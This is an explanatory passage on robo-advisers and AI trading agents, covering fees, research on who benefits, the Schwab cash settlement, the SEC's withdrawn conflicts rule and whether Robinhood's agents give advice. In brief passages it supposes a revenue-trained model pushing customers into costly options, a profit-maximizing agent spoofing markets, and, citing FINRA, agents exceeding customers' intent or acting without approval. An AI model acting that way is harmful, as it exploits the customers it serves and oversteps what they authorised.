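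Some robo-advisers also offer tax-loss harvesting. If a fund that cost $5,000 falls to $4,000, the software sells it and buys a similar one. An American client who owes 15% tax on gains from other investments can use the $1,000 loss to cut this year's bill by $150. But the new fund cost only $4,000, so she will owe the $150 later if it recovers to $5,000 and she sells. Most of the benefit comes from delaying the tax. If she invests the $150 at 7% for 20 years, it grows to about $580, which leaves her $430 ahead after paying the $150, before tax on the growth. Clients gain nothing from this in retirement accounts, because the government doesn't tax trades inside them.

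A robo-adviser sells a share of the market return, so millions of people can use one at once without reducing each other's returns. Some robo-advisers depart from market proportions, for example by holding more of the shares that look cheap relative to the companies' assets. Their clients are active investors by Sharpe's definition, and other investors have to hold less of those shares.

### What the fee costs over 30 years

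A client who invests $10,000 and earns 7% a year before fees would have the following after 30 years:

| Yearly fee | Return after the fee | Value after 30 years | Lost to fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | $76,123 | $0 |
| 0.05% | 6.95% | $75,063 | $1,060 |
| 0.25% | 6.75% | $70,964 | $5,159 |
| 1% | 6% | $57,435 | $18,688 |

A cheap index fund costs about 0.05%. Wealthfront and Betterment, two large independent American robo-advisers, have long charged 0.25%, and human advisers often charge 1%. Clients of a robo-adviser usually also pay the fees of the funds it buys.

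Paying 0.25% instead of 0.05% costs this client about $4,100. The service is therefore a poor deal for someone who would otherwise have bought and held an index fund, but a very good one for someone who would have kept the money in a savings account. At 2% interest, $10,000 grows to only $18,114 in 30 years.

The five largest American robo-advisers managed $283 billion in 2020, up from $30.4 billion in 2015, according to *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024). The 2020 total is more than a thousand times what Robinhood's agent accounts held in October 2026. Wealthfront had about $88 billion by mid-2025, though more than half was in cash accounts.

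Small accounts bring in little money for robo-advisers. A 0.25% fee on $5,000 is $12.50 a year, which wouldn't pay for one long phone call with a customer. Several large firms have left the business, including two in 2024, when Goldman Sachs handed its robo-advice customers to Betterment and JPMorgan Chase closed its American service. Firms that stay have a reason to look for other ways to earn money from their clients.

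### Who gains most

Rossi and Utkus followed more than 55,000 Vanguard customers who had managed their own investments and signed up between 2015 and 2017 for its advice service, which combines software with access to human advisers. On average, customers raised the proportion of their money in index funds from 46% to 81%, cut their cash from 19% to 2%, and put more into foreign markets.

Their portfolios became less risky without losing much expected return. Their Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of a safe investment by the standard deviation of returns, rose by 16.1%. For example, a portfolio has a ratio of 0.33 if it earns 5 percentage points more than a savings account and its returns have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the extra return falls to 4.9 points and the standard deviation to 12.6, the ratio rises to 0.39.

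The average fee on these clients' funds fell from 0.23% to 0.10%, but Vanguard also charged up to 0.30% for advice. For the median client, who had about $408,000, total costs could rise by about $690 a year, but Rossi and Utkus estimate that clients saved six hours a year, worth about $450. Even if the added cost were subtracted entirely from the return, the Sharpe ratio in the example would still improve by about 12%.

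The people who gained most had previously held few shares, few foreign investments and few index funds. They were also the most likely to sign up and the least likely to quit. But customers chose when to sign up, and some may have been about to diversify anyway, so Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive. Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020.

Wealthfront's 2015 cut in its minimum account, from $5,000 to $500, gives better evidence on who joins. Reher and Sokolinski used the company's records to compare middle-class customers, whom the old minimum had kept out, with richer ones. The middle-class group had about $1,000 to $42,000 of wealth. Its share of participants rose by 16 percentage points, or 107%, which implies an increase from about 15% to 31%. Before the change, most new middle-class customers had invested exactly $5,000, which suggests many would have preferred to invest less.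 The poorest fifth of Americans didn't join in greater numbers even at $500.

The researchers estimated the benefit using a model of how people save over a lifetime. New customers gained as much as they would from spending 0.8% more every year, which is $240 a year for someone who spends $30,000. People over 55 gained 1.7% and people under 35 gained 0.6%. Many of the younger customers would eventually have saved $5,000 and joined anyway, while older people with small savings had less time to reach that amount.

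The 0.8% gain is calculated, not measured. It assumes that the robo-adviser's portfolios will return about 2 percentage points a year more than those people build themselves, partly because they hold more bonds and more of the shares that have earned higher returns in the past. The gain would be 70% smaller without better diversification. The diversification benefit is more dependable than the extra return, because spreading money across more companies reduces risk whatever the market does.

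D'Acunto and his co-authors studied a different kind of tool, which an Indian broker introduced in July 2015. It started from the shares a customer already owned, used three years of prices to calculate a better mix, and let the customer make all the trades with one click. It used individual shares instead of funds and traded only with the customer's permission.

Customers who had owned one or two shares roughly doubled the number they held, their portfolios became less volatile, and their returns improved. Customers with more than ten shares traded more and paid more in fees, but their returns stayed the same. Both groups became less prone to bad habits. The tendency to sell winners and keep losers, for instance, shrank by about 30%.

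People might start using such a tool just as they decide to trade more. To allow for this, the researchers looked at days when the broker's staff phoned customers to promote the tool. They compared customers who answered and used it during the call with customers who missed a call the same day. Most of the results held, but the fall in volatility disappeared. The comparison still isn't quite random, because it leaves out customers who answered and said no, and those who said yes may have been readier to change their investments.

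The broker's monthly trading fees rose by about 15% across all users. Nearly all of the increase came from customers who were already diversified, the group its tool helped least.

### How a free adviser earns money

Charles Schwab charged no advisory fee for its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, but required clients to keep part of their money in cash, as Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab* (2022) explains. The cash portion ranged from 6% to 29.4%, according to Financial Advisor's *Schwab To Pay $187M To Robo-Advisor Clients Over Hidden Fees*. Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

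If a client keeps 10% of a $10,000 portfolio in cash earning 1% a year and the rest earns 7%, the whole portfolio earns 6.4% a year and grows to about $64,300 in 30 years. That is about $6,700 less than a fully invested portfolio would reach after a 0.25% annual fee.

Cash can suit a cautious client, and a firm can legitimately make money from it. In *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the SEC objected to what Schwab told its clients between 2015 and 2018. Schwab said it used a disciplined method to set the amount of cash, but its own analysis showed that the cash would lower clients' returns under most market conditions for the same risk. Schwab paid $187 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

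A provider's choice of funds can create a similar conflict. If it puts $10,000 of a client's money into its own fund at 0.30% a year when a rival's equivalent charges 0.05%, it collects $25 a year that the client could have saved. Vanguard's service relied mainly on cheap index funds, so this conflict probably cost its clients little. Clients can check for this conflict by comparing fund fees, which is much easier than working out whether 10% is the right amount of cash to hold.

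Prompts to trade are harder to police. A broker's app can send alerts, rank shares by popularity or suggest an option, and a model can learn which of these gets each customer to trade. Option orders earn a broker far more than share orders, so a model trained only to increase revenue would probably learn to promote options, even if nobody at the firm had decided to.

### The rule the SEC dropped

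In July 2023 the SEC (2023) proposed a rule that would have required brokers and advisers to check whether the technology they used with investors put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. If it did, they would have had to remove the conflict or neutralize its effect, rather than just tell customers about it.

A broker's model might alert a customer that a share has jumped 8% at the hour when that customer is most likely to buy options. American brokers must already act in customers' best interest when they recommend a trade, but an alert that only reports a price may not count as a recommendation. The proposed rule would have covered the alert too, so the broker would have had to examine what its model was trained to achieve.

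The commissioners approved the proposal by three votes to two, according to comments from ICI, the fund industry's trade association. In *Statement on the Proposals*, Uyeda (2023), one of the dissenters, objected that the definition of technology would include spreadsheets, simple calculators and possibly an abacus. Firms would have had to document why each tool posed no conflict, and some might have stopped offering useful ones. Uyeda also argued that the SEC's 2019 rules on conflicts already covered most of the same issues, and that the SEC should use a narrower rule to close any gap for interactions that aren't recommendations.

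The other dissenter, Peirce (2023), accused the SEC in *Through the Looking Glass* of hostility to technology and of losing faith in disclosure, the principle that investors can make their own decisions once they have the facts. The proposal's supporters could answer that a broker gives every customer the same disclosure but can use a model to find what works on each one. A customer who knows that a broker profits from options still doesn't know why an alert arrived at a particular moment.

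The Schwab case gives some support to both positions. Existing law was enough to punish misleading statements about cash, though the penalty came more than three years after the conduct ended. But if Schwab had told clients plainly that it set the cash level partly to earn money, the SEC would have had a much weaker case, and many clients would probably not have read the disclosure.

Uyeda was right that the definition was far too broad, but the SEC withdrew the proposed rule instead of narrowing it. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) lists it among 14 proposals withdrawn in June 2025, including the one that would have put retail orders up for auction.

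### Old rules for new software

The SEC can still act against firms that lie about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about how they used AI. Delphia had told clients that it used their data to predict which companies would succeed. In April 2025 the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when workers were making them by hand.

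The SEC brought fewer cases of most kinds in the year to September 2025, according to Covington's *SEC Focused on Fraud as Actions Markedly Declined in 2025* (2025), but fraud remained a priority. False claims about AI fit that priority. A firm that described its model truthfully but used it to nudge customers into costly trades would be a much less likely target.

Regulators in America, Britain and the EU have mostly applied existing rules to AI. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), SEC chairman Atkins said that firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they deploy and for telling investors how they use them, but that the SEC won't dictate which models they use. *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) reported that the SEC's director of investment management told advisers in October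 2026 not to wait for guidance on AI.

The European Securities and Markets Authority told firms in May 2024 that they must act in their clients' best interests whether or not they use AI, and that their managers remain responsible for decisions the software makes. The EU's AI Act lists credit-scoring software as high-risk but doesn't list robo-advice. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has also relied on its existing rules, which include a duty to seek good outcomes for retail customers.

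### Does a trading agent give advice?

These principles work best when it is clear which firm gives the advice. Robo-advisers such as Wealthfront and Betterment register with the SEC as investment advisers and owe their clients a duty of care and loyalty. The law broadly defines an adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. Robinhood's agents also choose investments for particular people, but Robinhood doesn't accept that hosting them makes it an adviser.

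Robinhood compares acting on an agent's suggestion to acting on something found on the internet or heard from a friend, Roberts reported. The company's terms treat the agent's trades as the customer's own decisions, according to *Agents at the Gate* (2026), a LexBlog article by lawyers at Husch Blackwell. Robinhood has a reasonable case when a customer types "Buy $200 of Ford stock", because the customer made the choice and the software carried it out.

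The case is weaker when Maya asks an agent to research the market and invest her $1,700 as it sees fit. The agent then selects and buys securities for her, as a robo-adviser does. An outside agent connected to Robinhood can trade in only one of her accounts but can see the balances and past trades in all of them, so it has much of the information an adviser would use. When Robinhood launched the service in May, it told customers that the service "operates differently from traditional self-directed investing" (Robinhood, 2026).

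If the agent is giving advice, the Husch Blackwell lawyers say the adviser could be the developer of the model, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to customers. They expect the SEC to decide through individual cases that could take years. Robinhood can plausibly say that it supplies only an account to customers who connect their own agents. But it chose the models for the agents inside its own app, so under Atkins's principle it probably counts as the company that deployed them.

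Proving misconduct is another problem. American futures law forbids spoofing, placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone trades with it, usually to mislead others about demand. An AI agent told only to maximize profit might start spoofing even if neither its owner nor its developer intended it. The lawyers say it is unclear how a law that depends on intent would apply.

In June 2026 a group of House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) asked the SEC 13 questions, including when an agent or its developer must register and whether a customer's use of an outside agent releases the broker from any of its duties. They also asked the SEC to revisit the issues in its withdrawn 2023 proposal and to answer by July 31. A blogger who looked for a public reply on August 13 found none, but noted that lawmakers in the minority often wait a long time for answers (elmerdata.ai (2026),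 in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*).

FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, has gone a little further by naming AI agents as a new risk in its 2026 report on supervision, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. FINRA warns that agents may exceed what a customer intended or act without approval, and recommends that brokers track what agents do and decide where a person needs to step in. This advice to brokers doesn't make anyone the customer's adviser.

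Maya could complain if a robo-adviser put her retirement savings into options that expire within a week, because the portfolio would contradict her answers to its questionnaire. But if an agent on Robinhood did the same after she had switched off approvals, the trades would count as her own decisions under the terms she accepted. The SEC's October message to advisers doesn't help her with the agent, because it concerns firms that already accept that they are advisers.
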